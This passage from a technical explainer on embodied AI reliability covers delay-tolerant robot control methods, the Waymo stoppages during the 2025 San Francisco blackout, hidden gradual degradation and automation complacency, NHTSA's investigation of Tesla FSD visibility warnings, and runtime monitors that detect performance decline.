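where s is the current position and a₁ to a_d are the movements still to come. If the gripper is at 10 centimetres and will move 1 centimetre in each of three steps, the model receives 13 centimetres as its position, together with the current image.

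Tang and colleagues found that existing models make too little use of the position they receive for this to work without retraining. They therefore retrained the models on examples that pair one image with several later positions and the movements that followed each. Because the image stays the same, the model has to use the position to choose the right movement. The method does not increase the inference delay.

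On LIBERO, where scenes hardly change during a computation, π0.5 succeeded in 96.8% of attempts without delay. With VLASH, it succeeded in 97.1% with a delay of two steps and 94.6% with a delay of three. Kinetix, a set of simulated two-dimensional physics games that involve throwing, catching and balancing, is more demanding. With a delay of four steps in Kinetix, a small policy succeeded 81.7% of the time with VLASH and 51.2% without any correction.

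The team also had a physical robot return ping-pong balls. It hit 11 of 20 with VLASH and none with waiting, uncorrected switching or real-time chunking. VLASH does not predict where the ball will be, so its success presumably depends on a short delay and on the ball following a path like those in training. It would still fail with an object that changes course during the computation.

### FASTER

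FASTER shortens the wait for the first movement. An ordinary model puts all 50 movements of a chunk through ten rounds of refinement before sending any to the robot. Lu and colleagues noticed that the earliest movements are nearly final after very few rounds, because the current image and position largely determine them. FASTER finishes the first movement in one round and sends it to the robot immediately. It then completes the later ones in order while the robot moves, and stops when it has enough to last until the next chunk.

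The table gives the time to the first movement and the average reaction time, in milliseconds. The RTX 4060 is a cheaper desktop GPU.

| Model and GPU | First movement, before | With FASTER | Reaction, before | With FASTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 80 | 62 | 130 | 112 |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 303 | 239 | 470 | 372 |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 114 | 45 | 180 | 78 |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 400 | 129 | 600 | 229 |

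Using one round instead of ten shortens only refinement, so the total delay falls by less than a factor of ten. The figures for π0.5 on the RTX 4090 imply that each round takes about 2 milliseconds and that processing the images and instruction takes about 60, which FASTER does not reduce. X-VLA benefits more because it spends a larger share of its time on refinement.

At table tennis, π0.5 made 15 attempts with each method and earned half a point for a weak return. On the RTX 4090, it averaged 0.80 with FASTER, 0.53 with the retrained version of real-time chunking and 0.20 with uncorrected switching. On the RTX 4060, the averages were 0.47, 0.30 and 0.20. With so few attempts, FASTER's lead over real-time chunking could be partly luck. These scores can't be compared with the VLASH results because the robots, serves and scoring differed.

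FASTER requires retraining and can reduce accuracy. In a simulated test of five consecutive tasks, X-VLA completed all five in 64.5% of attempts with FASTER, compared with 70.2% without it. On Kinetix, FASTER succeeded 86.9% of the time and VLASH 81.3%, but that comparison assumed that FASTER cut the delay from four steps to one. With π0.5 on the RTX 4060, FASTER cut the minimum delay only from ten steps to eight, so its lead on Kinetix is weak evidence of how it would perform on a robot with that setup.

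### A slow planner with a fast local controller

Another option is to let the large model run slowly and have a small network respond to new images in the meantime. Yang and colleagues cite Helix, in which a model with 7 billion weights runs 7 to 9 times a second and a small network with 80 million weights runs 200 times a second.

A2C2 adds a small network of this kind to an existing model. At every step, the network adjusts the planned movement using the latest image. Agouzoul compared A2C2 with the other methods on LIBERO, using SmolVLA. The success rates are approximate percentages.

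| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps | Time per chunk (ms) | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected switching | 61 | 10–12 | 405 | None |
| Real-time chunking | 75 | 20 | 470 | None |
| Real-time chunking, retrained | 60 | 25 | 403 | Whole movement generator |
| VLASH | 57–61 | 56 | Not measured | Whole movement generator |
| A2C2 | 70 | 58 | 412 | Small added network |

A delay of 20 steps is realistic here, since 405 milliseconds is 20 steps at 50 commands a second. Both versions of real-time chunking lose most of their value at that delay because so much of each new chunk repeats the old one. VLASH's 56% is an upper limit because the experiment gave it the true future positions from recorded demonstrations. Real-time chunking's lead with no delay must come from another part of the set-up, possibly from computing new chunks more often. A2C2's 412 milliseconds includes one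 correction of about 7 milliseconds. Correcting all 50 movements of a chunk raises total computation by 75%, although the robot never has to wait for all of it at once.

Leap-VLA divides one model into a slow part, which interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast part, which receives fresh images and generates movements. Yang and colleagues tested how performance changed as the slow part's output got older. A version trained only on up-to-date output succeeded in 97.5% of LIBERO's Spatial tasks when the slow part ran every 0.2 seconds, 82.9% when it ran every second, and 61.4% when it ran every two seconds.

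Including outdated output in the training data raised the last figure to 91.8%. Giving the fast part the output's age, and hiding parts of old images during training, raised it to 95.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from distribution shift, because the fast part had not been trained on outdated information. However, the test suits this design because the objects and the instruction stay the same throughout. If a worker changed the instruction, the fast part could continue with the old task for up to two seconds.

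The split shortened the wait for most new chunks from 73.9 milliseconds to 26.7 on an RTX 4090D. But the two parts share one GPU, so a request that arrives when the slow part is due to run still waits about 74 milliseconds for both. That worst case determines the stopping distance, and it stays the same unless the slow part gets its own processor.

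## Dependence on networks and remote staff

A robot whose onboard computer is too slow for a large model can run that model in a data centre, and a remote operator can help a self-driving car when its software can't determine how to handle a junction. Both arrangements depend on a network connection that can slow down or drop, and remote help also requires an available operator.

### Cloud computation, remote advice and remote driving

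With *cloud computation*, part of the robot's sense-plan-act cycle runs on remote servers, so the robot needs a continuous connection. Unless a local controller can take over, network delay adds to the stopping distance, just as onboard inference delay does. If the connection drops, the robot runs out of planned movements when its current action chunk ends, often within a second.

*Remote advice* leaves the vehicle in charge of driving. A person answers a question, such as whether a blocked lane is closed, and the vehicle decides how to use the answer. The vehicle can tolerate seconds of delay if it waits somewhere safe. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to staff in the US and 250 milliseconds to staff abroad, both short compared with the time a person needs to look at the scene. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*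 (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless trucks should pull off the freeway by themselves if nobody answers.

*Remote driving* means that a person steers and brakes a car over the network, which requires constantly up-to-date video. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car going 50 kilometres an hour travels 4.2 metres in that time. Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort and at up to 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour, a speed at which the car travels 1.3 metres during the same delay. If the connection drops, the car has to stop itself.

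The senator's office found average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures, and no standard for how much delay is safe for remote advice. It treats the slower connections as a serious risk, but for a car that is standing still, an extra tenth of a second matters much less than a wrong answer or one that takes minutes. In the report's example, a remote agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car acted on it and passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, although Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice.

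### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

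In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals were dark by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for hours. It said it began recalling cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. Requests to remote staff surged at about 5 pm, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

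Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), give the number of stops as the number of cars. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. It had earlier refused to give regulators the figure, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported.

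According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and that one waited 53 minutes on hold. A state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to start connecting first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

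Outside experts criticised different parts of the system. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also objects to the cars' behaviour. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith writes, it arguably shouldn't count as able to drive without human backup. Koopman's criticism could be addressed by better staffing and an earlier suspension of service, but Smith's would also call for cars that can clear the road without help.

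### The mobile network's part

The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and experts suspected that cars had lost contact with remote staff. Waymo instead blamed the number of requests, and its filing does not mention the mobile network.

The surge in requests suggests that many cars were still connected, because a request from a disconnected car would not have reached the queue. The signal may still have been weak on some streets. Waymo has not published connection records for that evening, so it is unknown how much of the delay the network caused.

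### How a queue of requests grows

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's in San Francisco at the time. Each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes one member of staff 30 seconds. The average number of busy staff is

requests per hour × hours per request = 500 × 30/3,600 ≈ 4.2.

If the cars request help independently of each other, this number typically varies by about 2 (√4.2). A company with 20 staff would almost never have a queue.

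Now suppose the power fails and each car sends a request every five minutes. That makes 12,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 100 staff busy. The 20 on duty can answer 2,400, so the backlog grows by 9,600 an hour.

The backlog then grows more slowly, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. After 15 minutes about 760 cars are waiting, and the number levels off at 800. From then on, a typical car drives for five minutes and waits for 20.

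Average demand is a poor guide to staffing because cars' requests for help are not independent during a blackout. Every car runs the same software and meets the same dark traffic signals, so the same rule leads cars across the whole fleet to ask the same question. Stopped cars then cause congestion that makes other cars ask for help, which lengthens the queue further. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from that evening.

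Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long each took, but the 7,000 crossings allow a rough estimate of the staff needed. If every crossing had required a 30-second answer, the requests would have occupied about five staff if spread evenly over 11 hours, or about 58 if they all came within one hour. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, and not all of them could handle every kind of request.

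### Other fleet stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Firstpost reported that police attributed this to a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause. Some cars stood in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web (2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. After half an hour, the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue".

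Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the failure was more likely in the link between the cars and Baidu's central system than in the driving software. A failed link could explain why so many cars stopped together, but so could a fault in the central system itself. In either case, the cars' fallback left them stopped in traffic.

Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July, and some ran out of charge and blocked the road (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Connections were not the reported problem, but a car waiting in a queue for remote advice also uses up its battery, so a long enough backlog could leave it needing a tow.

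Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November. It tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The entry lists one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere. Acting early probably helped, but operators can't forecast a substation fire as they can a storm.

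### Cloud results that stay useful when late

Cloud computation can tolerate more delay if the cloud handles only what changes slowly. Peng, Ma and colleagues built CloudEdgeVLA on this idea (*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, 2026). A model with 7 billion weights in the cloud interprets the instruction and an image that may be old. A small network near the robot combines the latest cloud result with a current image and generates the movements without waiting for the cloud.

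In training, the cloud model processes both a current image and one up to 20 steps older. The system has to produce the correct current movement from either, with the loss

L = (1 − λ) · |â_fresh − a| + λ · |â_stale − a|.

Here a is the demonstrated movement, â_fresh and â_stale are the predictions from the new and old images, and λ sets how much weight the old image gets. An object's exact position in an old image is a poor predictor of the current movement, so the cloud model learns to send information about the task, while the local network handles positions.

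The team tested the system on LIBERO's simulated household tasks, with random delays of up to a fixed number of steps. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, across four task sets. VLASH is the method that corrects the robot's own position for delay.

| Longest delay (steps) | CloudEdgeVLA | VLASH | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| 10 | 91.0 | 56.3 | 12.2 |
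| 20 | 87.7 | 12.7 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 73.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

When a physical arm had to put a toy bear in a box, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with one second of added delay, and in 7 of 10 when somebody also moved the target. VLASH failed every time. However, the local computer was a workstation with a powerful desktop GPU, which a small mobile robot couldn't carry. Peng and colleagues also warn that a long disconnection can make even the task information wrong, so the robot still needs timestamps and a local fallback.

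### Commands that expire

A late command is dangerous if the machine carries it out as though it were new. The basic protection is to attach the time of the observation and reject the command when

t_now − t_observed > T_max.

The right T_max depends on how long the command's assumptions hold. If a car moves at 2 metres a second with half a metre to spare, a steering command stays valid for about a quarter of a second. "Pass the van on the left" may hold for a few seconds, until oncoming traffic arrives, and "the signals here are out of order" may hold for an hour. In a letter published with Interiano's, the robotaxi company May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands from remote staff, but it gives no time limits.

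For robot arms, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ActECC*, estimate how long an action chunk from the cloud stays usable. Fast or sharply changing movements use up the allowance sooner. The robot then asks for the next chunk as late as it safely can, after the longest wait w that satisfies

w + D + m ≤ T,

where D is the expected time for an update, m a safety margin and T the time for which the current chunk is still usable. With T = 800 milliseconds, D = 500 and m = 100, the robot can wait 200 milliseconds before asking. If the network slows and D rises to 900, no wait is short enough. The robot asks at once, and pauses or recovers if the chunk expires first.

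On a Jetson Thor running π0.5, this cut calls to the cloud from 21.4 to 11.8 per attempt. The arm's average deviation from human demonstrations fell slightly, from 66.0 to 61.4 millimetres. Zheng and colleagues did not report success rates, so it is unclear whether the arm completed more tasks.

When remote staff answer requests that can expire, the software has to remove expired requests from the queue and show staff the current scene. Otherwise, if each request in the blackout example expired after two minutes and the car then sent a new one, staff working through a 20-minute queue in order would spend nearly all their time on expired requests.

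### Local authority and request priorities

The surest way to shorten the queue is to let the cars handle more situations without asking staff. Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out" at dark signals, as its director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One human decision then replaces thousands of answers. In the queue example, 20 staff could keep up if each car requested help no more than once every 25 minutes.

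The drawback is that a confirmation sometimes prevents a mistake, and a wrong decision about a region affects every car in it. A narrower rule would let a car finish what it has started. It could ask permission before entering a junction, but once inside it would drive out without waiting for a reply, provided its own sensors show a clear path.

Ranking the remaining requests by urgency helps. A car blocking an ambulance should come before one that is parked safely, and a car at the front of a jam before the cars it is holding up. Waymo told the city that it had introduced such a system, along with automatic alerts when requests about dark signals surge, but didn't disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars. Ranking doesn't add capacity, however. If there is work for 100 staff and only 20 are on duty, most cars still wait, so an alert has to lead quickly to fewer cars on the road or fewer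 requests.

### Tests with the connection cut

Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want extra permit conditions for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants backup remote operations. Legal scholars quoted by Smart Cities Dive propose that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Waymo told the utilities commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rule-making.

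A useful test would cut one car's connection at the worst moments, such as halfway across a junction or while reversing out of a blocked street. The engineers would record where the car stops and how long it obstructs other traffic. They should repeat the test with a very slow but working connection, because a car may pull over when it detects a lost link but keep waiting for a reply when the link is only slow.

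Testing one car at a time would not have revealed the San Francisco backlog. To find such a problem, a company needs to simulate the whole fleet, with every car sending a request for remote help at once and only the usual Saturday evening staff on duty.

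## Why gradual loss of performance goes unnoticed

Gradual decline is hard to notice because each week looks much like the one before, whereas when a hundred robotaxis stop on a ring road, everyone nearby knows within minutes. Some of the features that make embodied AI systems dependable, such as feedback control and spare sensors, also help hide the decline.

### No component crashes

Standard software checks often miss small errors that produce plausible values. A watchdog timer restarts a program that has stopped sending signals on time, and a range check rejects impossible values, such as a negative distance. Neither reacts when a forklift's software reports that a pallet is 4.2 metres away and the true distance is 4.0 metres.

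A silent failure, as Or defines it, is a case in which the system authorises a movement that is actually unsafe, or one for which the evidence is too weak. Under the second criterion, a forklift that drives blindly down an empty aisle has failed, even though the trip counts as a success in the success rate.

Success rates are also slow to fall because most tasks leave some room for error. Suppose a forklift's forks fit into a pallet with 5 centimetres to spare on either side, and its sideways errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 centimetres. A loose camera mount then adds an error in one direction that grows by half a centimetre a month.

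| Month | Added error (cm) | Successful jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 99.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 97.7 |
| 6 | 3 | 90.9 |
| 8 | 4 | 74.8 |

In the first four months, the added error uses up 40% of the clearance, but the success rate falls by only about 2 points. In the next four months, the success rate falls by 23 points. A manager who looks only at the success rate has little reason to inspect the camera until most of the clearance is gone.

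### Feedback that compensates for wear

A speed controller compares the measured speed with the target and adds power until the two match. If wear leaves a motor with a fraction h of its original effect, the controller needs

u = u₀ / h,

where u₀ is the share of full power that the same job needed when the motor was new. Say a forklift needed 60% of full power on a level floor. When h has fallen to 0.75, the controller uses 80% and the speed is still exactly right. The reserve runs out at h = 0.6, and only then does the forklift slow down. On a ramp that needed 80% from the start, it runs out at h = 0.8, so a forklift that works perfectly on the level may already be struggling on the ramp.

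The extra effort shows up in the motor current long before the speed changes, but someone has to monitor the current to notice it, and few warehouses can watch one machine as closely as NASA watched its Mars rover Spirit. In mid-2004, a few months after landing, Spirit's right front wheel began to draw two to three times as much current as the others, although the rover could still drive. Engineers who were monitoring the motor currents drove the rover backwards, dragging the wheel to spare it. The wheel's motor stopped for good in March 2006.

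Retries hide wear in a similar way. If a robot arm may try a grasp three times, and each try independently succeeds with probability p, it completes the job with probability

1 − (1 − p)³.

When the success rate of each grasp attempt falls from 95% to 80%, the share of jobs completed falls only from 99.99% to 99.2%, while the number of failed grasps per job rises nearly fivefold.

### Spare sensors and fleet averages

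When sensor fusion masks a failed sensor, nobody replaces it. Suppose a car can drive on either of two sensors, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in any month. If mechanics replace a failed sensor within a day, the chance of having both out at the same time during a year is about 0.008%. If nobody notices the first failure, the chance is about 1.3%, roughly 160 times higher.

A fleet's average success rate can hide one machine's decline. If one forklift in a fleet of 200 drops from a 99% success rate to 80%, and each forklift does 100 jobs a day, the fleet's average falls only from 99.0% to 98.9%. Chance alone typically moves that average by about 0.07 points from day to day, so the drop is easy to miss. It would be clear in the faulty forklift's own record, which would show about 20 failures a day instead of one.

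An average can also hide a decline in performance under particular conditions. Suppose that in March a fleet of forklifts does 10% of its jobs at dusk, and completes 90% of those and 99% of its daylight jobs. By June, dirt on the cameras has lowered success at dusk to 70%, while daylight success is still 99%. But longer days have cut the share of dusk jobs to 3%, so the overall success rate is 98.1% in both months. The company discovers the problem in autumn, when the forklifts do more jobs in poor light.

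### Health checks that rely on the faulty data

A health check often uses the same data as the system it checks. For example, the collision monitor relied on the planner's mistaken estimate. Camera monitors that use confidence scores have a related weakness. They can't flag an object the detector missed, because that object has no score.

Suppose a monitor tracks the detector's average confidence. On a clear day, the detector finds five nearby cars with 95% confidence and five distant ones with 60%, for an average of 77.5%. Fog then hides the distant cars and lowers confidence in the nearby ones to 85%. The average rises to 85%, so the monitor shows an improvement even though the detector now misses half the cars.

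A monitor can instead measure the image, for example by counting overexposed pixels or checking for sharp edges. This works well for strong glare, but fog is harder to detect because a washed-out view of a busy road can resemble a clear view of an empty one.

### People who stop watching

Many companies rely on a person to catch what the software misses. But people tend to monitor a system less carefully when it usually works, which is known as automation complacency.

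*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which forty people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. An automated system monitored the engine gauges, and participants had to step in when it missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its misses than people whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught the misses efficiently regardless of the system's reliability. Complacency therefore seems to depend heavily on having other tasks to do, as a warehouse supervisor in charge of ten robots normally does.

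Rarity alone makes faults harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people corrected many of these misses when they could change a hasty answer. A supervisor watching a slow robot may have time to do this, but a driver at motorway speed usually won't.

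A more reliable machine can still be safer even if its supervisors miss a larger share of its faults, because there are fewer faults to miss. In 1,000 images, a miss rate of 7% on 500 tools leaves 35 undetected, while a miss rate of 30% on 10 tools leaves 3. But a company will overestimate its safety if it tests supervisors with frequent faults and assumes that they will catch the same share of rare ones.

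Drivers who are watching the road can still fail to intervene. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested 76 drivers on a track, in a car that steered and braked almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The car ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it, despite reminders to supervise and explicit instructions about the system's limits. In the researchers' interpretation, these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it.

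Field records fit this pattern. In an earlier analysis of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, NHTSA identified 211 in which the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The agency says such a crash can happen when a disengaged driver meets a situation that Autopilot cannot detect or handle. Crash records leave out drivers who were paying attention and braked in time, so they cannot show what share of drivers had stopped watching. The three experiments used faults with a clear beginning. A slow decline is presumably even harder to notice, because it gives a supervisor no single event to react to.

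### The US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Several of these causes may have combined in crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded and to warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this software works well enough, both when visibility drops suddenly, as when a car turns into low sun, and when it drops gradually, as when fog thickens. The agency has not found a defect so far.

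NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 the agency closed that evaluation with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The summary that opened the new stage covered 3,203,754 vehicles and listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

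In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Fog or glare may weaken both the detector and the software that is supposed to check it, which would explain both failures, but NHTSA has not published enough about the software to confirm this.

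NHTSA has not said how many seconds of warning the drivers had. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop. The car would cover that distance in 3.5 seconds at its original speed, so a driver warned any later cannot avoid a stationary obstacle by braking alone. A driver who takes an extra second to look up needs 4.5 seconds of warning. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA therefore asks Tesla for the time between the view first becoming obscured and the system detecting it, and for the times between detection, alert and disengagement.

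#### The softer alert

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested how the changes affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to step in. Without the chime, a driver who is looking at a phone instead of the screen may miss the alert, and complacency makes this problem more important.

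There may have been a good reason to soften the alert. If the old one often sounded in harmless conditions, drivers would have learned to ignore it, and a quieter one might have kept them heeding the serious warnings. The same letter includes a request for every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections or needless braking in poor visibility, and for whether any of them caused the software to miss more real cases. The softer alert can't explain all nine crashes, because the fatal one happened on 28 November 2023, before the alert was changed.

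#### The update and the missing data

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an improved detector the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and the agency's concerns extend to the updated version.

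Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Even if it does, fog and dust are a separate problem, because they scatter light before it reaches the camera.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. A search for crashes in fog with FSD on will miss any that nobody labelled that way. Nine known crashes among 3.2 million cars is therefore a poor measure of the risk. A useful rate would need the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility, but the mileage requested in the July letter is broken down by month, model and driving mode, not by weather. Many miles in clear air could make the average crash rate look low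 even if the rate in fog is high.

#### "Radar Saves Us"

During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency now wants the related messages, test records and technical reports. In its July letter, NHTSA says the document appears relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

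The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the document almost certainly contains an analysis of situations that radar catches and cameras miss. That is plausible, but the title is weak evidence, because the document could concern one older radar, a few unusual cases or a proposal that later tests contradicted. The same article quotes messages in which Musk, who had argued publicly against radar, conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. The test records that NHTSA has requested would be much better evidence of what Tesla knew than the title or the messages.

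#### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla says publicly that the driver remains responsible. Its manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that direct sun, fog, rain and other causes of low visibility "can significantly degrade performance". The warning is clear, but the drivers in the test-track experiment had also received clear instructions, and more than a quarter of them crashed.

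Tesla's advertising may also have raised drivers' expectations. NHTSA lists 15 public examples and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post whose video described trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". The agency says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

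Most of Tesla's detailed defence is confidential. Tesla argues in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that competitors could learn from its technology and its internal analysis of FSD. One later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore cannot check how Tesla decided that its update might have affected three crashes.

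Tesla had to answer the July letter by 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. In early December 2026 the engineering analysis was still open, and there had been no recall.

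## How monitors detect a slow decline

A developer can test a forklift's distance estimates against measured distances. During ordinary work, nobody measures the true distance to each pallet, so a runtime monitor has to rely on other quantities that tend to change with performance.

### Signals available during normal work

| Signal | Possible sign of decline | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
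| Sensor health | The lidar returns fewer points from the same shelf | The shelf holds darker boxes |
| Disagreement between sensors | Camera and lidar place a pallet 3 cm apart | The two readings come from slightly different moments |
| Prediction error | The forklift moves 4% less than its commands should produce | The floor is wet |
| Control effort | The motor draws more current at the same speed | The loads are heavier |
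| Retries | An arm needs a second grasp more often | A supplier has changed the packaging |
| Human takeovers | Staff step in twice as often | New staff are more cautious |
| Test against a known target | A fixed marker appears 1 cm out of place | Somebody has moved the marker |

Comparing measurements taken under similar conditions rules out many of the harmless explanations. A rise in motor current means more if the forklift was climbing the same ramp with the same load. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists other signs of decline, including repeated replanning, longer task times and more frequent use of safety filters. Any of these can appear while every job still succeeds.

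Disagreement between two sensors shows that a sensor has moved, but not which one. *FlowCalib* (2026) warns that software that always adjusts the lidar to match the camera can make matters worse when the camera is at fault. Its method therefore checks a car's lidar alone, using the apparent motion of fixed objects. When the car drives straight ahead, walls and poles should appear to move straight back, so a steady sideways drift suggests that the lidar has turned.

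Calculating an exact correction to the alignment between camera and lidar can take too long for a moving car. In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) train a network to detect only whether the two sensors are still aligned. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) describes software that calculates a correction but applies it only if a confidence check passes, because a bad correction would do more harm than the original error.

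Measuring a known target gives the strongest evidence, because it provides a correct answer to compare with, which the monitor otherwise lacks. The forklift's loose camera mount adds half a centimetre of error a month, on top of random errors of about 1.5 centimetres. If the forklift measures a fixed marker 25 times and averages the results, the random error shrinks to 1.5/√25 = 0.3 centimetres. After two months the added error is 1 centimetre, which is easy to detect even though the forklift still completes 99.6% of its jobs. However, checking against a marker in a bright corner doesn't show how well the forklift performs at dusk.

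### Why unfamiliar inputs are a weak guide to failure

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, measures how far the current image, or the network's internal values for it, lies from the training data. It needs no correct answers to compare against and no examples of failure. But it measures only how unfamiliar an image is, and networks often handle unfamiliar images correctly or fail on familiar ones.

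A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can raise false alarms and also miss failures. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 92.4% of attempts with new backgrounds, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every new background would have been wrong more than nine times in ten. In *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a physical robot arm poured coffee beans into a bowl. Spills happened partly by chance, during movements much like those in training, and a few stray beans barely changed the image.

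Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested two monitors that score the novelty of camera images. Their AUROCs for distinguishing failed moments from successful ones were 0.86 and 0.85 in simulation but only 0.54 and 0.61 on the physical arm, not much better than chance. In simulation, the AUROCs fell to 0.66 and 0.56 on tasks left out of the monitors' training. Physical scenes vary in many ways that don't affect the task, and that variation probably obscures the useful signal.

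The paper's own monitor instead uses the internal values of π0.5 to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot progresses more slowly than in a typical successful run. It scored 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 overall on the physical arm, but 0.26 on the coffee beans, which is well below chance.

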